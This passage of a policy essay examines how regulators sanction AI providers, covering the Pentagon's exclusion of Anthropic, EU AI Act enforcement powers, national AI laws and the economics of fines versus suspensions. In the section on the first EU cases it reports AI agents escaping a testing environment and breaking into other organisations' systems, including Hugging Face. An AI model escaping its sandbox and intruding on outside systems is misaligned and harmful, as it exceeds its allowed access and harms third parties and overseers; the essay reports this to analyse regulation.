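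On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic received a formal designation days later. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and it estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, which is easier to explain if it depended on the model than if the danger was urgent.

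The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The government's records did not show that officials had considered a milder measure. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings.

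The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. It voted two to one to let the Pentagon continue excluding Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product to deny some function, whatever its motive. The majority found that Anthropic was excluded for refusing the contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

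Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry group, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

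Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing, reasonably, that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But a buyer can do that by ending a contract. Calling the company a national security risk and telling others to avoid it goes much further, and an AI regulator with vague powers could do the same to a provider whose politics it disliked.

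### Safeguards against political use

Published criteria would make such misuse harder. The law could allow a restriction only when tests or incidents showed a specified danger, so a provider's public statements or contract terms could not justify one. It could also require officials to explain in writing why a narrower restriction would not work. Without that requirement, a court may accept a wish to avoid delay as sufficient reason, as the appeals court did. The criteria should also cover lifting a restriction, because officials can weaken a sanction out of political favour as well as impose one out of hostility. ZTE regained its suppliers after a president intervened, whereas Boeing had to carry out measures it had agreed with the FAA.

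A restriction could expire after 90 days unless the regulator renewed it with current evidence, so that it wouldn't continue just because nobody wanted to reopen the question. But a provider might wait for the restriction to expire instead of fixing the fault. Wells Fargo had to repair its controls because its asset cap had no end date. The regulator should therefore be able to renew a restriction as often as necessary, as long as it shows each time that the fault remains.

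A quick appeal matters most to firms that a long wait would seriously harm. The 2018 law gives a company 60 days to ask for judicial review (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The appeals court in Washington expedited Anthropic's case but refused to pause the exclusion and took 200 days to decide. Lin's provisional order came 17 days after Anthropic sued. An AI law could give an independent panel with technical staff a few weeks to decide appeals, and leave the restriction in force meanwhile only if the regulator could show an immediate danger.

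These rules work better if the official who imposes the restriction wants nothing else from the firm. Hegseth was negotiating a contract with the company he was threatening, and Trump was negotiating over trade with China when he intervened for ZTE. An independent safety regulator would have fewer bargains like these to make. Its powers should come from a law about AI safety rather than national security, because American judges defer heavily to the government when it invokes national security.

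## The sanctions in current AI law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a safety law with graduated sanctions. Under the Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, oversees general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission is less independent than a specialist safety regulator would be, because it also negotiates trade for the EU.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains.

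### From information requests to recalls

The Commission's powers form a ladder, though the law does not require it to climb the steps in order.

| Step | What the Commission can do | If the provider does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss its concerns before a formal request | No direct penalty |
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers | Fine |
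| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts | Fine for withholding access |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | Turn the provider's promises into legal duties | The Commission can reopen the case |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can enforce payment |

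The European Commission's *Article 91* requires an information request to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers. Sources disagree on how soon the Commission can fine a provider for not answering. Stan reported that refusing a request is finable on its own, and Article 101 supports that reading. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission has to send a second request first. Similarly, under EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple request" without being fined, but not a formal decision demanding the same information. The AI Office may be copying this practice, since Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that its first letters were titled "Simple request for information".

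A provider knows far more about its model than the regulator does, a problem that an evaluation can address but written answers cannot solve. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, since a provider that could watch the tests might prepare for them, as some factories once prepared clean areas for pollution inspectors.

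The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. This is stricter than the card industry's system, where merchants choose and pay their own assessors. The rule may leave few people to appoint, because many of the best testers of advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

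After gathering evidence, the Commission can use *Article 93* of the EU AI Act to ask a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A withdrawal request only has to be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission can make one without first imposing a fine or finishing an evaluation. A provider would probably argue in court that a withdrawal without an evaluation was disproportionate.

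The provider can try to avoid these measures by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Australia's financial regulator relied too heavily on a similar tool, enforceable undertakings. The Commission is partly protected from the same mistake because it can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments, the commitments don't work, or the provider gave misleading information to obtain the decision.

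### How the fine backs a market restriction

The measures in Article 93 are worded as requests, but Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a company that fails to comply with them. The maximum fine is the same 3% or €15 million that applies to the original violation. EU law therefore uses fines to enforce licence action, not simply as an alternative to it.

This limits the threat. If the example provider withdraws its model from the EU, it loses about €11 million a day in profit. If it refuses, it faces a fine of at most €1.2 billion. A provider that cared only about money would therefore obey a withdrawal order it expected to last less than 110 days and ignore a longer one. The break-even point is the same as in the earlier comparison of suspensions and fines.

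The fine gives a provider a stronger incentive to comply with a restriction when the EU accounts for a small share of its turnover. If the example provider made 5% of its turnover in the EU, withdrawing for a whole year would lose it €1 billion in sales, which is less than the maximum fine. If the share were 50%, it would have a financial reason to refuse any withdrawal longer than 44 days.

Refusal would probably cost the provider more than calculated here. The Commission might fine it separately for the original violation, and with two maximum fines the example provider would break even only after 219 days. The Commission could also make a new request and fine the provider for ignoring that one. Hospitals and public bodies would be reluctant to keep buying a model that the Commission had told the provider to withdraw.

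A fine that grew each day would close the gap, but it is unclear whether the Commission can impose one. Article 101 explains how to set the amount of a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that accumulates until the company obeys, but it sets no maximum and does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose such a payment. A provider facing a daily charge would probably challenge it on that ground.

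The maximum fine is higher relative to turnover for small providers. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. For a start-up with €100 million, the €15 million maximum is 15% of turnover. The Commission must still find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and set a proportionate fine that takes account of how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. On appeal, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

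Public disclosure has no comparable role in this series of sanctions. Articles 91, 93 and 101 do not require the Commission to publish its requests, or even its fines. The Commission must inform a board of national representatives about fines "as appropriate". Officials can name a company in a speech or press release, but the law does not set out when they should.

### Emergency orders and the timetable for a fine

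A dangerous model could do serious harm before the Commission finishes its case for a fine. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

The Commission must meet two conditions. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. There must also be a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to a violation but the Commission has not yet proved one. If a provider followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would need to rely on Article 93 instead.

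Both legal tests look fairly easy to meet in the opening case, where the provider's own evaluations had found a dangerous ability before launch. The results would show the danger, and releasing the model without adequate safeguards would suggest that the provider had not reduced a risk it knew about. But the Commission would first have to learn of the results, and a provider could be slow to share them.

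The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures and no special timetable for contesting them. General EU law gives companies a right to be heard and to ask a court to suspend a decision, but a provider could lose weeks of sales first. The Commission's power to impose these measures is also open to challenge, and no court has ruled on it. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings. A provider could argue that a power to ban a model before proceedings begin is neither, and that only legislators could have created it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict sales.

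Once the Commission opens proceedings, the provider has stronger protection. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can then ask to see the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts normally get access to unredacted documents, under conditions that protect other firms' secrets.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if it was continuous, from the day it ended. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in the EU's courts does not count. The long limit helps the Commission build difficult cases, but at the 10% return assumed earlier, a €1.2 billion fine paid after ten years is worth only about €460 million today.

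These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### High-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act covers systems that companies and public bodies use for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or controlling borders. This part regulates the finished system and its use more than the underlying model. National authorities do most of the enforcement and can fine deployers as well as providers.

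Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act bans outright, such as some forms of social scoring
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most other rules, including those for high-risk systems
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information

Small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower. A small firm with €10 million in turnover could be fined at most €300,000 over a high-risk system, but up to €15 million as the provider of a general-purpose model. Legislators may have thought that only large companies would build such models.

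National authorities can also take a system off the market. If they find that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules, they tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not act, they can ban or restrict the system in their own country and notify the Commission and other member states. The authorities do not have to fine the company first. Unlike the Commission's request under Article 93, a national ban does not depend on the company's consent.

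Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives both dates.

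The delay also affects deployers, some of whom will have to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty also begins on 2 December 2027. Until then, a hospital or employer that skips the assessment does not violate the AI Act, although it may still break privacy or discrimination law.

### The first cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

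The Commission's first cases concern general-purpose models. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission's new powers took effect days later.

Until then, the AI Office had been very cooperative, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests asked how companies protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers of advanced models had not received the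 safety questions because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and made formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Accounts differ on whether the requests about the incidents went out in August or October. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

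On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

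So far, the AI Office's response looks like the lower half of an enforcement pyramid. It began with cooperation, moved to formal questions when the voluntary answers fell short, and then asked more. It is too early to tell whether it will go further or repeat the Australian regulator's mistake of staying near the bottom. Five months after the incidents, the AI Office had not imposed a fine or restricted a model. California suspended Cruise three weeks after a crash, and Italy acted against ChatGPT in ten days, though both cases involved products already in public use.

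The Commission was also slow to name the companies. In August Virkkunen would not identify who had received requests, but in October she named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview and mentioned several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The two companies had already disclosed the incidents, so the public learned little from this about what had gone wrong. It did show that the regulator was asking questions, which other providers may have noticed.

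In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Checking will take more staff, as only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

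### Whether the law covers testing

The European Commission may have no power to punish the lab incidents, because they happened during testing. That uncertainty makes them the first real test of the EU AI Act's limits, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Two provisions favour the companies. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market or enter service, as quoted in Apollo Research's analysis of the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, as Open Future (2025) notes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service, according to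 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

An unnamed Commission official gave a different interpretation, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

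The comparison gives a reason for the law to cover escapes, but it does not show that the law does. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, and losing control of a model would not normally count as doing so. Scannell therefore has the better argument on the wording alone. But a court might doubt that legislators meant to protect an activity that had left the laboratory and was harming outsiders.

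The Commission has other arguments that rely less on the escape. A model can count as on the market without a public launch. According to Freshfields, the Commission's own examples include some models that a company uses only in its internal processes. The Act's introductory notes suggest that internal use counts if it is essential to a product sold to others or affects people's rights. It would be harder to call a model a research prototype if the company was already using it to run or build its products. Apollo Research similarly reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external.

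The Commission could also focus on models that were already on sale. Their providers have a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an escape during a test might be evidence that a provider's risk assessments were generally poor. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be strongest if the tested model was a version of one that customers were using.

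Even if the companies win this dispute, they still have to answer questions about the models they sell, and the Commission can fine them for misleading answers. But the Commission would have no sanction for the kind of harm that prompted the cases. Ordering a withdrawal would not help much either, since a provider cannot withdraw a model it has never released.

### Laws outside the EU

Few other governments have given a regulator as many powers over advanced AI. The table lists the main sanctions in each law, but general laws on privacy, fraud or product safety may impose others.

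| Law | First step | Maximum fine | Disclosure by the regulator | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Lawsuit by the Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Yearly summary of incidents without company names | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Lawsuit by the Attorney General | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Yearly reports by a new state office | None |
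| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Investigation and an order to correct | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No specific power | Order to stop the violation |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Investigation, guidance and advice | None | The government may publicise serious cases | None |
| China, generative AI measures | Warning, public criticism or an order to correct | Set by other laws | Public criticism of the company | Suspension of the service |

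California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models before releasing them and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can sue a developer that does not comply, but no official can order it to take a model down. If the state proved the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released models without the promised risk assessments, the penalty would be at most $1 million for each violation, which the example provider earns in less than 15 minutes. The law therefore has to rely largely on customers, journalists and competitors, who can use the documents that companies publish to check whether they keep their promises.

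New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's. It drops the ban on unsafe releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The higher fine for later violations is a modest escalation, but a large provider could absorb $3 million as easily as $1 million.

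South Korea's law lets the government issue strong orders but backs them with a very small fine. Since January 2026 its science ministry has been able to investigate AI companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, which the example provider earns in less than half a minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that cared only about money would therefore disobey almost any order that affected its sales, which is an extreme form of the weakness in the EU's Article 93. Korean companies may obey anyway because they depend on the government's goodwill in other matters, but foreign providers have less reason to obey.

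Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. It directs companies to cooperate with the government, which can look into cases where AI has violated people's rights and then give the company guidance or advice. Officials have said they could name companies in serious cases. This makes Japan the closest example of a system that relies on persuasion and disclosure. Executives there may take an official rebuke more seriously than executives elsewhere, as Braithwaite observed of Japanese regulation in general. The law is also too new for there to be evidence on whether naming an AI company changes its behavior.

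Where no other law sets a penalty, China's 2023 rules for generative AI let authorities warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Fines come from other laws. Since January 2026 the cybersecurity law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations, and the privacy law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

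Many public chatbots in China also have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. This requirement works much like a licence and makes a suspension easier to enforce. But the same rules prohibit content that the government considers a threat to its authority. Officials can therefore use them to censor a model as well as to make it safer, so a suspension in China is weak evidence that a model was dangerous.

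## Which sanction should come first for unsafe AI

EU law allows the European Commission to restrict a model before fining its provider, but doesn't require it to. Economists have a strong argument for relying on fines first. The main objection is that a fine may come too late.

### The economic case for fines

A fine moves money from the firm to the public, which can spend it on something else, while a suspension takes a useful service away from people without giving it to anyone else. If both deter equally well, the fine does less harm to society.

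Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, turned this into a proof. In their model, a person gains *g* from a harmful act, and the state catches offenders with probability *p*. An offender then pays a fine *f* and spends time *x* in prison, where each unit of time is as bad as losing α in money. The person commits the act if

*g* > *p*(*f* + α*x*)

Suppose the punishment includes prison time and a fine that is less than the offender's wealth. The state could shorten the prison term slightly and raise the fine by an equivalent amount. The expected punishment would be equally severe, so the same people would offend, but the state would spend less on prisons and offenders would lose less time. The state could repeat this swap until the fine takes everything the offender has or no prison time is left.

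Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, note that most of their analysis of prison carries over to other non-monetary sanctions, such as probation and community service. Applying it to licences is a further step, but a larger fine can replace a suspension in the same way. Suppose the example provider faces a €600 million fine and a 55-day EU suspension that would cost it another €600 million in profit. A €1.2 billion fine would deter it just as strongly, and its customers could keep using the model.

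Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, makes an exception for offenders who cannot pay a large enough fine, a problem Coffee called the deterrence trap. Only the 3% cap limits the example provider's fine, so the economic argument supports raising the cap before suspending more products. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, adds that the state should design costly sanctions so that it rarely has to impose them. Ayres and Braithwaite put licence revocation at the top of their pyramid for the same reason.

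Disclosure could sometimes achieve most of a fine's deterrent effect. In a model by the economists Fluet and Mungan, the state's best policy can be to impose only a symbolic punishment and spend money on detection purely for its effect on offenders' reputations. But Armour and colleagues found no reputational loss when firms harmed third parties, so disclosure would suit faults that endanger a provider's own customers better than those that endanger third parties.

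### Why a fine can come too late

Polinsky and Shavell's 1984 model treats prison only as a deterrent and leaves out incapacitation, which is the main reason to take an unsafe AI system offline. A fine imposed a year after release does not stop the system from causing harm during that year.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention matters most when harm is hard to reverse or happens quickly, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also point out that if the law responds only afterwards, victims suffer the harm first and then have to seek compensation through a slow and uncertain process. But prevention requires predicting the harm, and regulators can easily over-restrict a technology with so many uses.

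In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that supervising firms after the fact fails to manage risk when AI acts on its own. A user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses how to pursue it, and its behaviour can drift over time. Knowledge of the risks is also scattered among the developer, the companies that adapt the model and the final user.

This is a particular problem for fines under the EU's AI Act, because the Commission must show intention or negligence, and a provider can reply that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. That defence is much weaker if the provider had found the danger in its own tests. Reed and colleagues offer legal analysis rather than measurements. Microsoft funded their work, but their proposal to regulate more of the AI supply chain would probably add to Microsoft's own duties.

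### One failed evaluation, three orders

Suppose the example provider's new model fails a safety evaluation because it will run hacking tools against outside networks. The provider releases it anyway, and the regulator soon finds out. The comparison below relies on these assumptions:

- While the hacking feature is on, the expected harm to the public is €40 million a week.
- Switching it off costs users €5 million a week and the provider €10 million a week.
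- The repair takes 12 weeks, and a provider that stalls does not start until it has to.
- Persuasion and a warning letter take four weeks each. A fine takes 52 weeks, and an order to switch off the feature takes two.
- A provider that cooperates immediately is not fined, while one that stalls risks the maximum of €1.2 billion.

The costs are close to those in the earlier example of a partial restriction, converted from months to weeks.

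The order of sanctions matters only if the provider stalls. If it switches off the feature when the regulator first contacts it, the danger ends within days under any of the three orders.

| | Original pyramid | Fines only | Disclosure and licence action before fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Persuasion, warning, fine, order to switch off the feature | Fine | Public warning and order to switch off the feature, then fine |
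| What the regulator must prove before the danger ends | A violation, and that milder steps failed | A violation, with intention or negligence | An urgent danger and strong initial evidence of a violation |
| Weeks until the danger ends | 62 | 52, if the provider obeys once fined | 2 |
| Expected harm by then | €2.48 billion | €2.08 billion | €80 million |
| Cost to users during the repair | €60 million | €60 million | €60 million, before the case is proved |
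| Provider's gain from stalling, before any fine | €620 million | €520 million | €20 million |
| Chance of the maximum fine that would cancel this gain | 52% | 43% | 2% |

The pyramid does worst here, even without the criminal penalty that Ayres and Braithwaite included, because the regulator spends eight weeks on persuasion and warnings that the provider ignores. The comparison is a little unfair to Braithwaite, who describes starting at the bottom as a presumption, so a sensible regulator would skip steps in a case like this.

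If the regulator could impose the fine in 26 weeks, the expected harm would fall to €1.04 billion, still 13 times as much as with an early order. A penalty of more than €10 million a week would make stalling unprofitable. But for the penalty to work as quickly as the order, the regulator would have to charge it before proving its case, which would remove one of the main advantages of a fine.

If the evaluation was faulty and the feature is harmless, the early order costs users and the provider €180 million over the 12 weeks without it. If the danger is real, acting 50 weeks sooner than under fines alone prevents €2 billion of expected harm. The order is therefore worthwhile if the regulator thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the danger is real.

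Suspending the whole model is much harder to justify. If hospitals depend on it, as in the earlier example, a 12-week suspension would cost users and the provider about €2.3 billion. Acting 50 weeks sooner would prevent only €2 billion of expected harm, so the suspension would cost more than it saved even if the regulator were certain of the danger. The comparison supports restricting one feature early, but not early suspension as a general rule.

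### Protective stops and punishments

Much of the disagreement about the order of sanctions comes from using "suspension" for two different things. A protective stop keeps a dangerous product or feature off the market until the firm fixes the fault. A punishment responds to what the firm has already done, so fixing the fault does not end it. Cruise's suspension was largely a protective stop, since the company could return once it showed it had corrected the problems. The 30-day suspension a judge proposed for Tesla was a punishment for past marketing.

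A protective stop requires evidence that the product is dangerous now, whatever the managers intended, while a punishment requires evidence that the firm broke the rules, and often that it was at fault. Polinsky and Shavell give an economic reason for requiring fault before imposing a costly punishment. If courts judge accurately and the penalty is high enough, firms will meet the required standard and the state will never have to impose the punishment. That reasoning does not apply to a protective stop, which has to end a danger that already exists.

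A regulator can both suspend an unsafe feature and fine its provider. In the hypothetical case, it could order the feature switched off in week two, allow it back once independent testers confirm the repair, and fine the provider a year later for releasing the model. This is consistent with the economic case for fines, because the fine still provides most of the deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell's proof is about how to divide a penalty between money and prison, so a regulator can accept it and still stop a danger before collecting a fine.

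Disclosure divides in the same way, into an early warning to users and a later finding that the provider broke the law.

Some conflict remains, because a stop costs the provider money whatever its purpose. The provider may ask the regulator to deduct that loss from the fine. A deduction is reasonable for lawful business that a broad stop also interrupted, but not for lost profit from a feature the provider should never have released. A regulator might also leave a stop in place after the repair to avoid proving its case. Requiring the regulator to set the conditions for lifting the stop in advance would make this harder.

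Quick cooperation should reduce the fine but not cancel it. If it cancelled the fine, as in the simplified example, a provider could release every model too early, keep the profit from the first few weeks and switch off the dangerous feature when asked.

### When to skip steps

More severe harm is more likely to outweigh the disruption of an immediate stop, as it does in the invented case. If the hacking feature caused only €5 million of expected harm a week, less than the €15 million that switching it off costs users and the provider, a meeting and a deadline would be a better first step.

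The regulator should act on weaker evidence when the harm cannot be undone. If a chatbot gives customers the wrong price, the provider can compensate them. But if a model helps people design pathogens, the regulator has to act before the provider publishes the weights, because they cannot be taken back once published.

If a firm conceals a fault, the regulator has reason to skip persuasion, because persuasion works only if the regulator can believe what the firm tells it. Concealment also justifies a larger fine. If hiding test results lowers the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.2, Becker's condition requires a fine two and a half times as large. A provider that reports the same fault honestly should get a smaller fine and more say in how to fix it.

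A repeat violation suggests that the last repair or penalty did not work, so it justifies a stronger sanction and a stricter test before the product returns, as California concluded when Waymo's cars entered construction zones again. But a company with hundreds of products will have more violations than a company with one, so the regulator should look for repeats of the same fault, not just count violations. If the first violation could be catastrophic, the regulator should not wait for a second before imposing a strong sanction.

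### How the regulator finds out

Incident reports show how serious a harm was and whether it has happened before, but they arrive after the event and usually come from the firm responsible. Outside evaluators can find a dangerous ability before anyone is hurt and judge whether the harm it could cause would be reversible. But they can examine only what they have access to, and testing a model does not reveal what the firm's managers knew about it.

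Whistleblowers are the best source of evidence that a company is hiding something, because a failed evaluation may exist only in the company's files. Curl and Rozenshtein note that outsiders can't easily observe some things, such as whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments. Enforcement then depends on whistleblowers, audits or investigations, which take more resources than direct observation and give a less complete picture. An employee may know only some of the facts, so a tip is usually a better reason to demand documents than to restrict a model immediately.

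Using several sources can make detection much more likely. Suppose an incident report has a 10% chance of revealing a violation, an outside evaluator 30% and a whistleblower 20%. If these chances are independent, there is a chance of about 50% that at least one source reveals it. The real figure would probably be lower, because a company that hides results from evaluators may also pressure its staff to stay quiet.

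### Competition between developers

Competition can make a violation more profitable. In the earlier example, the provider gained €300 million by skipping safety tests, and a €1.2 billion fine deterred it if the chance of punishment was above 0.25. If a rival's upcoming launch doubles the value of an early release, the same fine deters the provider only if that chance is above 0.5.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied sanctions in a model of an AI race. In each round, companies choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast, and the first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *r*. If all companies are unsafe, they earn prizes *s* times as fast but keep only a share 1 − *r* of them on average. They would therefore all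 be better off developing safely if

*s*(1 − *r*) < 1

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, companies are better off all developing safely when the risk is above 33%. But a safe company racing an unsafe one never wins, so companies tend to choose unsafe development unless the risk is above 78%. Sanctions are useful when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

Han and colleagues let safe companies slow down unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed. When the prize was large enough, a sanction that stopped the rival completely favoured safe development across that whole range. Below 33%, though, strong sanctions could suppress fast development that would have left the companies better off.

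The results held when unsafe companies could also be caught and lose their earnings for that round, because the final prize was much larger than those earnings. This suggests that a fine based on current profits may do little to deter a company racing for a much bigger prize, while slowing the company down can work.

This may not apply directly to regulators, because in the model rivals impose the sanctions, perhaps by refusing to share knowledge, and they always know who was unsafe. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. If it hurt the public too, sanctions would be justified at lower levels of risk than the model implies.

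The basic race model, introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019), already included a chance of detecting unsafe companies in each round. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) limited the sanction to companies that had promised to be safe and then broken the promise. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the range where sanctions are useful, without suppressing low-risk innovation. The Commission's power to make a provider's commitments binding uses a similar idea.

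Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of the AI race. Unsafe choices moved a player forward faster but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. In exploratory analysis, they were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

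If companies behave similarly, increasing an already large penalty may achieve little. A provider returning from a suspension would also be behind its rivals and might be tempted to rush safety work to catch up, which is another reason to have independent testers check the repair. But the experiment had no regulator, and its participants were not making decisions for large companies with legal departments.

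Competition does not always make AI less safe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-take-all races, when several developers may be able to succeed side by side. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a provider's model bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally increased investment in safety. The paper's analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement and sufficiently large fines, so it does not help a regulator choose between a fine and a suspension.

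### Simulated regulators

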